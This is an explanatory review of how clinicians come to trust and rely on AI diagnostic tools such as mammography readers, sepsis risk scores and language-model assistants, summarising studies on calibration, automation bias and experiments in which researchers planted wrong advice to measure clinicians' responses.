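# How clinicians rely on AI diagnostic and decision-support tools, and what happens when the tools change

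## What does it mean to rely on a diagnostic AI tool to the right degree?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice to help with a decision about a particular patient. Hospitals have used simple forms for decades, mostly fixed rules such as a check for drugs that interact badly. Many newer tools use artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train a model on large numbers of past cases, and the model then scores or describes the current patient. The clinician usually still makes the decision, so the benefit to the patient depends on how good the advice is and whether the clinician follows it in the right cases.

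Clinicians learn which cases those are largely by using the tool. That knowledge can go out of date when suppliers update software, hospitals buy new scanners or regulators change what a tool is allowed to do.

### Four kinds of tool

Transpara, an image reader made by ScreenPoint Medical, analyses the X-ray images from a breast screening examination and scores the risk of cancer from 1 to 10. Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran two versions of it on 117,709 past examinations from the Norwegian screening programme (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 2026). In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, two radiologists read the examinations that Transpara scored as high-risk, and one read the rest (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026).

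Risk scores are calculated from the patient's record. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, scores the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes for patients in the emergency department or on a ward. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using its second version (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

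An alert interrupts the clinician. A familiar example is the warning that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug that clashes with another. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) counts this kind of warning among the older, rule-based systems. The boundary between alerts and risk scores is loose, since a hospital can turn any score into an alert by setting a level that triggers it.

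A language-model assistant answers typed questions in prose. OpenEvidence, a widely used American example, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026). Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of queries. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their specialty, where they are presumably less able to spot a wrong answer.

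### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from research on aircraft, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) begins with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. After the navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

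Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is how far the tool's output changes the person's decision. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, because workload, time and self-confidence also affect it. For example, a nurse may trust an alert but have no time to act on it. A junior doctor may distrust a sepsis score but follow it because the ward's protocol requires it.

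Questionnaires about trust are therefore a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the advice (r = 0.43), and accounted for about 18% of the variation. Clinicians' self-reports and behaviour are also only loosely related. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, with a model's estimate beside them. One participant agreed with the model on 29% of images and two agreed on every image. Adding explanations made the group more confident but had no significant effect on trust or reliance.

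*Trust in Clinical AI* (Browne, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as matching trust to what the system can do, and keeping it matched as that changes. This is calibrated trust. If every radiologist simply trusted a neglected tool more, they would dismiss fewer of its correct flags but believe more of its false ones. Trust also needs to vary with the kind of image, because a radiologist whose trust is right on average but the same for every kind will rely on the tool too much in some cases and too little in others.

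Lee and See write that trust can rest on a tool's performance (its record of results), its process (how it arrives at them) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). Each can give a clinician reason to discount an output. For instance, the first version of the Epic model included antibiotics among its inputs. A doctor who knows this (process) can see that a high score after an antibiotic order may partly reflect a colleague's existing suspicion. A doctor who knows that a mammography tool was trained on screening images (purpose) has reason to be cautious when a patient has come in with a lump.

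Whether trust is calibrated depends on the tool as well as the user. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) points out that nobody can assess calibration directly without independent evidence of how well the system performs. A clinician's statement that "I know when to trust it" is evidence only of confidence.

One way reliance goes wrong is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers both missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it and acting on a flag that is wrong. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) reports that in medicine the effect is strongest when the software labels a case as normal, which matters in screening because almost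 every case is normal. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) notes that highly accurate automation increases the rate of automation bias, so clinicians become less able to catch the failures that remain.

### How researchers measure reliance

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the usual method of measuring reliance to older research on how people take advice from one another. Participants give an answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. Researchers can compare all three with the correct answer.

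Suppose a radiologist reads 200 images this way, marking each as cancer or no cancer. (The numbers are invented.) The radiologist and the tool agree from the start on 170 images. They are both right on 165 of these and both wrong on 5. They disagree on the other 30 images.

| First answer | Tool's advice | Final answer | Outcome | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the tool | 12 |
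| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 4 |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. This radiologist accepted wrong advice in 4 of the 10 disagreements where the tool was wrong, and rejected correct advice in 8 of the 20 where it was right, so both rates were 40%. The final answers were right on 183 images, or 91.5%, which is better than the radiologist alone (87.5%) but worse than the tool alone (92.5%). Accepting all of the correct advice and none of the wrong advice would have given 97.5%.

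Simpler measures miss nearly all of this. The radiologist's final answer matches the tool's on 93% of images, but this overstates reliance because most of those matches are obvious cases where the two agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice already agree. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one. Here, the radiologist switched to the tool's answer in 16 of 30 disagreements, or 53%. That figure would be the same if all 16 switches had been mistakes, so it does not show whether the reliance was appropriate.

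Researchers have not settled on one way to count over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used the disagreement cases, as above, and ten that used a more traditional count over all cases. For the same radiologist giving the same answers, the traditional count adds the 5 images where both were wrong, so over-reliance becomes 9 out of 15, or 60%. Under-reliance becomes 8 out of 185, or about 4%. Readers therefore need to know which denominator each study used before they can compare rates across studies.

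For numerical estimates, researchers measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. A sonographer who estimates a fetal age of 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and settles on 213 has a weight of 0.65, the average that Nicolson and colleagues found. Their participants' mean error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7, while the model's alone was 9.4, so the group would have done better by moving further towards the model's estimates. However, sonographers don't train to judge fetal age by eye, and they may defer more readily on an unfamiliar task.

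Most of this literature has two limitations. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. The method also requires people to give an answer before they see the AI's output, and a sepsis score that refreshes every 15 minutes leaves no clear point at which to ask for one.

### What a flag is worth

The right degree of reliance depends on the tool's accuracy, which takes a few measures to describe. Imagine that 10,000 people attend breast screening and 80 of them have cancer. This is about the rate that Larsen and colleagues found, with 937 cancers in 117,709 examinations.

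The tool gives each examination a score and flags those above a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that it flags. At 90%, it flags 72 of the 80 cancers and misses 8. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. At 90%, it correctly leaves 8,928 of the 9,920 healthy people unflagged and flags the other 992. Of the 1,064 people flagged in total, 72 (6.8%) have cancer.

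Specificity could fall to 75% while sensitivity stayed the same if, for example, a new scanner's images raised the tool's scores for healthy breasts. False flags would then rise to 2,480, and the share of flags that are cancers would drop to 2.8%. A flag would multiply the odds of cancer by 3.6 (90% divided by 25%), down from 9 (90% divided by 10%), so it would deserve much less weight even though it looked the same on the screen. The absence of a flag would mean almost what it did before, since about 1 in 930 unflagged people would have cancer, compared with about 1 in 1,100. A radiologist who uses the tool to decide where to look harder would therefore need to change how they rely on it much more than one who uses it mainly to clear normal images.

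These figures are close to those of a real tool. If a score of 10 counts as a flag, the Norwegian results for the newer version of Transpara work out at 83% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 6.2% of flags were cancers. No screening programme could recall all the flagged women for further tests. In an interim analysis of the MASAI trial, the recall rate was 2.2% with AI support and 2.0% without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) gives the trial's specificity as 98.5%, which in the 10,000-person example would mean about 149 false recalls instead of 992. Using a tool like this one properly therefore means overruling most of its flags, since radiologists could not otherwise keep the recall rate that low.

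Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy people, and raising it does the opposite, even though the model stays the same. To compare models without picking a threshold, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The newer version of Transpara had an AUC of 0.93.

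### Why an average is not enough

Clinicians can infer little from a good AUC about how to respond to the next alert. Wong and colleagues tested the second Epic model at four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 in one system and 37 in another, so a score of 30 would set off an alert at the University of Michigan but not at Emory in Atlanta. The system with the best AUC also didn't have the most believable alerts. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUC was 0.92 and 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was 0.85 but 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, largely because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

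The right degree of reliance also depends on how one measures the tool's accuracy. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the same model had an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. The per-prediction count included roughly 24 false alerts for every true one, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences.

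Clinicians need to know the tool's capability profile, the pattern of cases in which it does well and badly. The newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a screen that did not find them. The tool is strongest on cancers that radiologists already catch, so the lower figure is more relevant to a radiologist who hopes it will catch what they miss. Google's mammography system has a different profile. In British screening data, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) found it particularly strong on invasive cancers and on women attending their first screen.

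Clinicians carry some version of this profile in their heads, a picture of when the tool is right and when it errs that researchers call a mental model. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) treats this model as what people use to decide whether to rely on an AI, and proposes that developers describe how the system performs on particular groups of cases. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed experimentally that people's mental models, and how well person and AI perform together, depend on how simple the conditions are under which the AI errs, and how consistently it errs under them. A slightly less accurate tool that fails in one recognisable situation could therefore serve a clinician better than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably.

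### Three ways the profile can change

A clinician's accurate understanding of a tool can become wrong when the supplier changes the model, its inputs or its threshold. When Larsen and colleagues moved from an older version of Transpara to a newer one, the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers given that score barely changed, so what a radiologist had learned about the tool would have become more outdated for screen-detected cancers than for interval cancers.

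Even when the software stays the same, new equipment, different patients or a new way of recording data can make the data it receives differ from the data its developers used. Researchers call this dataset shift. Google's team encountered it when running its mammography system on live cases at 12 sites, without letting the system influence care, and had to recalibrate the threshold.

Finally, a regulator or supplier can reclassify the tool, which changes what users may do with it or what it shows them. For example, an image reader that could only advise a radiologist might gain permission to clear low-risk examinations by itself. Its scores could be as accurate as before, but a radiologist would no longer review the low-scoring examinations and might not get the chance to catch a cancer the tool had missed.

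## How do clinicians learn when a tool can be relied on?

Clinicians first hear about a tool from the supplier's trainer, a published study or the hospital that bought it. They then use it, see some of its mistakes and adjust how much they rely on it. Some tools also show an explanation beside each output, which should let a clinician judge that output without knowing the tool's track record. Researchers have tested several of these sources of information separately, though often on students or members of the public.

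### Training and stated accuracy

Few clinicians have seen the validation data behind the tools they use, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. Many want to see such data, and want it to come from their own hospital. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, a survey of Swedish breast radiologists, 25 of 47 would trust AI readings to a high or fairly high degree. Some added that they would first need proof that the system had been tested on their site's mammography machines. Goh, Ng and colleagues (2025) found in *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* that radiologists in Singapore had most confidence in systems tested on local patients. Wanting local evidence is reasonable, since the Epic sepsis model behaved very differently from one health system to another.

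Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested how much an introduction to an AI tool affects people's trust in it. The 418 participants were members of the British public, not clinicians, and the tool assessed images of skin lesions for melanoma. For each of 15 cases, participants saw the image, a melanoma score, a reliability score (how closely the image resembled the model's training images) and a saliency map highlighting the parts of the image that most influenced the model. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

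Everyone first learned how to read the display and how accurate the system was overall. One group saw no examples. A second group saw two high-confidence predictions, a third saw two low-confidence predictions, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the model's answer even though the lesion was the same.

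Only this last warning had much effect, and the effect was inconsistent. Ventura and colleagues measured how far people's ratings were from six indicators of the tool's performance. After adjusting for differences such as general trust in AI, they found that the warned group differed from the group without examples on three of the six indicators for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. It made no difference whether the examples showed the model at its most or least confident.

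The researchers also found no sign that people's judgement improved over the 15 cases. Participants never learned the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. The set of cases each person saw seemed to matter more than the introduction. It accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the tool's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. But much of the 31% may come from how the gap is calculated. The tool was right more often in some sets than in others, so a person who gave every prediction the same trust rating would have a smaller gap in some sets by luck. The set of cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

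### First cases and later feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people do find out whether the advice was right. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser and answered each one again. In most cases the adviser was a language model, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it.

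Over the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers. Experiments 1 to 3 used psychology undergraduates and Experiment 4 used American adults from an online panel, so none of them tested clinicians.

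| Experiment | Deciders in these conversations | Feedback after each answer | Followed adviser that had always been right | Followed adviser that had been right half the time | Followed adviser that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
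| 4, AI adviser | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | 123 adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The percentages can be compared only within an experiment, because Experiments 1 and 2 ended on a question the participant was unsure about and the other two generally didn't. Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly chose who received it. With feedback, participants followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance, so the unhelpful assistant's four wrong answers in a row had not measurably reduced its influence.

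In Experiment 3, the assistant's final answer was always wrong, and it concerned the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. So 67% of these students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, after seeing the assistant get four others right. It was reasonable for them to trust the assistant after that feedback, but their trust made them more likely to accept a wrong answer when its accuracy changed.

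Students without feedback could tell to some extent when the assistant's argument was bad. When they disagreed with it during the first four conversations of Experiment 3, they came to accept 81% of its true claims but only 48% of its false ones. However, they didn't carry their doubt over to the next conversation.

Trust also started high. In Experiment 4, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI adviser on the first question, before it had any record, adopted its answer, compared with 50% for a human adviser. The AI's figure was 90% after a perfect record, which was not a significant increase, and 55% after a mixed record. A fairer comparison, with the same balance of true and false claims, did show a rise from 74% to 90%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly begin by trusting these systems and lose trust when they see errors.

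Clinicians may well start out warier than these students, and they know much more about their subject. The students' first answers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. When Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments, true claims had almost no advantage over false ones among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points among those who were 90% confident. The results probably apply better to a doctor asking an assistant about an unfamiliar specialty than to a radiologist reading a mammogram.

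People often don't change their stated beliefs about an AI's accuracy, even when they get prompt feedback. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 answers, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its future accuracy. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate didn't change.

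The researchers compared these estimates with a standard rule for updating beliefs, which treats a starting belief as if it came from a number of past cases. Under this rule, someone who believes a tool is 80% accurate, as firmly as if they had seen ten cases, should lower their estimate to about 73% after one error (8 right out of 11). On average, participants changed their estimates by about half as much as the rule required. Many estimates did not change at all, while those that did changed by nearly the full amount. Estimates were more likely to change after a bigger surprise. Some participants may have left estimates unchanged because they were rounding or were reluctant to move a slider by a few points, so people may have learned somewhat more than they reported.

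### Why medicine gives poor feedback

Jones's participants learned the correct answer as soon as they made their decision, but a radiologist who clears a mammogram usually gets no feedback. If the woman has cancer, it may be discovered months or years later, after the radiologist has read thousands of other examinations.

Clinicians may not learn much from the late result either. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. In 82 of them (68.9%), radiologists could see no sign of cancer on the earlier mammogram even in hindsight. A radiologist who had agreed with a tool's low score on one of those images would find no visible mistake to learn from.

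The clinician's decision also affects which outcomes become known. If a radiologist dismisses a flag, the patient has no further tests, and a correct flag looks the same as a false one until a cancer appears. With sepsis, treatment can prevent anyone from ever learning whether an alert was correct. If a doctor gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient stays well, the drugs may have stopped an infection, or there may not have been one. Early alerts also go off while patients still look well, and *Harnessing artificial intelligence in sepsis care* notes that such alerts can seem premature and reduce trust. Ward staff could therefore learn to distrust a tool in the cases where it gives them the most time to act.

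Clinicians learn more from everyday experience about a tool's false alarms than about its misses, because a radiologist can often see at once that the tool has marked something harmless on an image. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a case study of a Swedish hospital, a radiologic technologist called the AI system very accurate and added that it rarely flagged a false finding. A tool that rarely flags false findings could still miss many real ones.

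### What long use teaches

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 Thai radiologists who had used AI on chest X-rays daily for four years. One said, "We've learned what it often gets wrong and check those again." They said their tools mistook nipple shadows, heart-monitor leads and bone for disease, and could mislead on tuberculosis, which doctors usually diagnose with the help of the patient's history. This kind of mental model should help most, because radiologists can recognise the situations in which each error occurs.

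Several clinicians said they read the film and formed a preliminary diagnosis before looking at the AI's output, then went back to the film to examine any disagreement. Working in this order lets them compare the tool's output with their own opinion in every case. However, if they and the tool both miss a tumour, the routine will not reveal it.

Other clinicians had rougher rules. One of the Swedish breast radiologists trusted AI on easy cases but much less when the breast tissue was difficult to assess. Some ward staff said they distrusted sepsis warnings partly because of frequent false alerts and the resulting fatigue, according to *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*. Staff in English hospitals weighed sepsis alerts alongside their own judgement, and *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* suggests that the alerts may help new and less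 experienced staff most.

None of these interviews or surveys compared the clinicians' beliefs with the tool's actual errors. The Thai radiologists' accounts are detailed and plausible, but a radiologist who is right about the nipple shadows could still be badly wrong about how often the tool misses a small tumour.

### Judging one output at a time

A clinician who doesn't know a tool's record can still try to judge each output on its merits. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) had 20 physicians in Japan read 20 written cases based on real patients. Each case came with a list of ten possible diagnoses from AI Monshin, a program that questions patients on a tablet in the waiting room. The list included the correct diagnosis in half of the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to judge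 the list explicitly, by saying whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on it.

They were right 61.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their own diagnoses were correct in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% among the ten physicians who didn't have to make this judgement. The difference was not significant, and the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

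When the physicians judged the list correctly, they made the right diagnosis 54.5% of the time. The published figures imply about 21% when they judged it wrongly. Getting the diagnosis right could be what helped them judge the list, since a physician who has already worked out what is wrong with the patient can simply look for it there. The difference therefore doesn't prove that calibrated trust improves diagnosis.

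Developers add explanations partly to help clinicians judge when to rely on a tool. Nicolson and colleagues tested an ultrasound model that estimated fetal age and showed which parts of the scan resembled parts of its training scans. Adding these explanations to the estimate reduced participants' mean error from 15.7 days to 14.3, which was not a significant improvement, and some participants got worse. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Participants who said the explanations had helped tended to improve, but neither experience nor anything else the researchers knew beforehand predicted who they would be.

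A larger experiment on brain scans gave a similar result. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, but the extra gain was not significant.

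Explanations should be most useful when the model is wrong. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Their accuracy was about 73% without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

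The team had also trained some models to be biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. These models cut the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heatmaps reduced the loss to 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density. This was a clue to the bias, but clinicians had to work out for themselves that the model was using low bone density as a sign of age, because a heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced the model.

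Language models can give their reasons in words, which are easier to follow. *Do I Trust the AI?* found that physicians' trust depended on whether the reasoning was coherent, was clinically feasible and anticipated possible risks. These are sensible criteria, but a wrong answer can meet them all. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, physicians favoured some wrong outputs and passed over some correct ones. They made fewer of these errors with an agentic version of OpenAI's o3 model, which can carry out several steps by itself, than with a non-agentic version. The measure of trust was crude, though, because physicians ranked the outputs and the researchers counted anything below first place as distrusted.

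Jones and colleagues tested more directly how an assistant's arguments affect whether people accept its answer. In Experiment 3, some students saw only a line stating the assistant's answer, while others could ask it questions and hear its reasons. On the final question, where the assistant's answer was always wrong, 17% of those who saw only the answer adopted it, compared with 42% of those who had discussed the question with the assistant.

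Citations let a clinician check a tool's answer against outside sources. Focus group participants in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* considered OpenEvidence trustworthy because it cites its sources, and they believed that, unlike ChatGPT, it does not invent facts. But a citation protects a clinician only if someone opens the source and checks that it supports the answer.

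### Colleagues

The evidence on how colleagues influence clinicians' reliance on a tool comes mostly from interviews with clinicians. One of the Thai radiologists thought that newly graduated doctors were more likely to accept AI outputs without question. Another said that some doctors accept a wrong output because they are afraid to reject it. Developers interviewed in the same study wanted training with every new installation, and one had noticed that doctors who helped to develop a tool understood it better. An experienced radiologist can quickly warn a colleague about nipple shadows, but the study did not measure how often radiologists give such warnings or how accurate the warnings are.

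Clinicians also judge advice by a standard they learn from colleagues, which may not suit AI. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about AI systems presenting errors confidently. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistake usually shows in a question they forgot to ask or in the uncertainty in their voice. In Experiment 4, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI adviser. The narrower gap for the AI gives the surgeon's view some support, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

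## How closely does clinicians' reliance follow a tool's accuracy?

To test how closely clinicians' reliance matches a tool's accuracy, researchers give clinicians cases with known answers. They deliberately make the tool's advice wrong in some cases and record how often the clinicians follow it.

### Mammograms with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading breast images. The radiologists believed that a new AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

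The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones, who averaged more than 15 years' experience.

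The tool's suggestions were right 10 times out of 10, then 28 times out of 40, and the radiologists were not told of the change. They would face much the same situation if a tool they trusted got worse without notice. But every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so without a comparison group that skipped them, the experiment cannot show how much they mattered. They may have mattered little, since most of the online participants in Jones and colleagues' last experiment adopted an AI adviser's answer before the adviser had any track record.

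Radiologists in a screening clinic would probably do better than this. The tool erred on 30% of mammograms, which *Augmentation or erosion?* notes is far worse than tools in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings.

### Language models with planted errors

A written diagnosis can mislead physicians too, even when they don't have to look at it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

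Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from graded the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given error-free recommendations and 73.3% in the group whose recommendations contained errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group, compared with 76.1% in the other group.

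NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations in the second group were still correct, and some physicians never looked at them, so these averages probably understate the effect on a physician who read a wrong one. The course clearly didn't fully protect physicians from wrong recommendations. It may still have helped, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no untrained group.

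*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial of a way to help physicians notice the errors. In the trial, 72 physicians worked through six cases with a newer version of ChatGPT, which again gave wrong advice in three. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the judgements of three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

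This suggests that physicians can adjust their reliance if a signal shows them which answers are doubtful. However, the traffic light is in effect a second opinion from other models, and it would be less useful if they made the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

In a third experiment, reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians through an online survey panel, without independently checking their credentials. Each participant read 21 short invented cases with a language model's diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected the advice. The advice was deliberately wrong in 11 cases. Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%).

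The participants made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation and 52% if they had rejected every one. They also trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, before they learned which ones were wrong. In one version of the test, average trust fell from 5.38 on the fourth case to 3.56 on the fifth, the first with a wrong recommendation, but 16 of the 34 participants still accepted it.

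Participants never gave their own diagnosis, and nurses don't usually make this kind. Some may have accepted wrong advice because they could not solve the case themselves, which is different from abandoning a correct answer.

The first four recommendations were always correct and the fifth was always wrong. Of the participants, 41% accepted the fifth, compared with 51% for later wrong recommendations, even though they had received feedback on earlier errors before seeing the later ones. This suggests that early successes were not the main reason people accepted errors. If they were, acceptance of wrong advice should have been highest at the fifth case. This evidence is weak because the cases themselves differed.

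### Comparing answers before and after advice

The gap between clinicians' accuracy with correct advice and with wrong advice reflects both the help from correct advice and the harm from wrong advice. It may also reflect differences between the cases, because a tool's errors can fall on images that are unusually hard or easy for people. To separate these effects, researchers need to know what the clinicians would have answered alone.

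*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) studied reliance on AI among 223 dermatologists, most of them recruited through a German professional association. The dermatologists were told that the AI was 80% accurate overall. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After each rating, they saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers had made the AI wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

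Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a similar sequence with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, who looked for signs of injury or disease on X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant read three of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital, giving a first opinion before seeing a heatmap and then the model's verdict, with a percentage for its confidence. The model's errors were real. It had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and it was 99.3% confident in one of its wrong verdicts.

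The table shows participants' accuracy before and after all the advice. The dermatologists' figures are worked out from the published counts.

| Participants | Tool right: before advice | Tool right: after advice | Tool wrong: before advice | Tool wrong: after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 67.3% | 70.5% | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Student radiographers | 44.3% | 57.3% | 59.0% | 49.4% |
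| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 64.3% |

After seeing the AI's advice, the dermatologists were 27 percentage points more accurate on images where it was right than on images where it was wrong. But 16 points of that gap existed before they saw any advice, because the images with wrong advice happened to be harder for them. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 7 points.

The model's correct verdicts raised the qualified radiographers' accuracy by nearly 15 points, and its wrong ones lowered it by about 4. Their final accuracy was still almost the same whether the model was right or wrong, because they had started out much better on the examinations that it got wrong. A simple comparison of final accuracy would therefore mislead in the other direction, since it could wrongly suggest that they had ignored the model.

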